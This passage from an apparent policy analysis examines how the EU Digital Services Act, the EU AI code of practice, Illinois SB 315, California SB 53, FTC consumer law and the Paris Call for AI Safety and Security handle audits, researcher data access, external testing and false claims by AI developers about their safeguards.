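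The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company met its legal duties, but doesn't have to certify any particular misuse figure. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential or dangerous details, but it must send the full version to the regulators and explain what it left out. This is better than letting the company alone decide what to withhold, though the public still has to trust the regulators' judgement.

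Researchers have two ways to request data. The first, which AlgorithmWatch used, covers only publicly accessible data, so it works much better for posts on X than for private chats. The second is for vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They apply to a national regulator, which then orders the company to provide the data. A company that resists has to persuade the regulator, whereas X could turn AlgorithmWatch down itself.

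The company can ask the regulator to change a request if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, or if the company doesn't have the data. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. The ground of not having the data matters for AI because developers don't keep some customers' conversations. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the technical procedures for sharing data, but according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), legal, technical and organisational barriers were still holding back research at the end of that year.

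### Other rules on testing and false claims

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues note, signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Those evaluations concern the most serious risks, so an evaluator could meet this requirement by testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, without checking anything the developer has published about fraud.

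Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, which include publishing a safety framework. Such an audit could be purely procedural, like the reviews Anthropic promised in 2025.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could break this law by inventing a block rate for biological weapons, but probably not by inventing one for ordinary phishing, because the harm would rarely count as catastrophic.

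American consumer law covers a wider range of claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC could therefore act against a developer that advertised a 95% block rate without measuring it, even if nobody could prove the true rate. The FTC would find it harder to bring a case over a figure deep in a system card, because few customers choose a chatbot because of such a figure. A developer that accurately reported a 95% block rate on its own 500 prompts could argue that it had told the truth, unless it had encouraged customers to think the figure described all misuse.

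International promises are weaker still. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. Similarly, Anthropic's own framework says that external parties will carry out evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's says that the company will work with them "when available and feasible". A developer could refuse every request to test its safeguards and still argue that it had kept such a promise.
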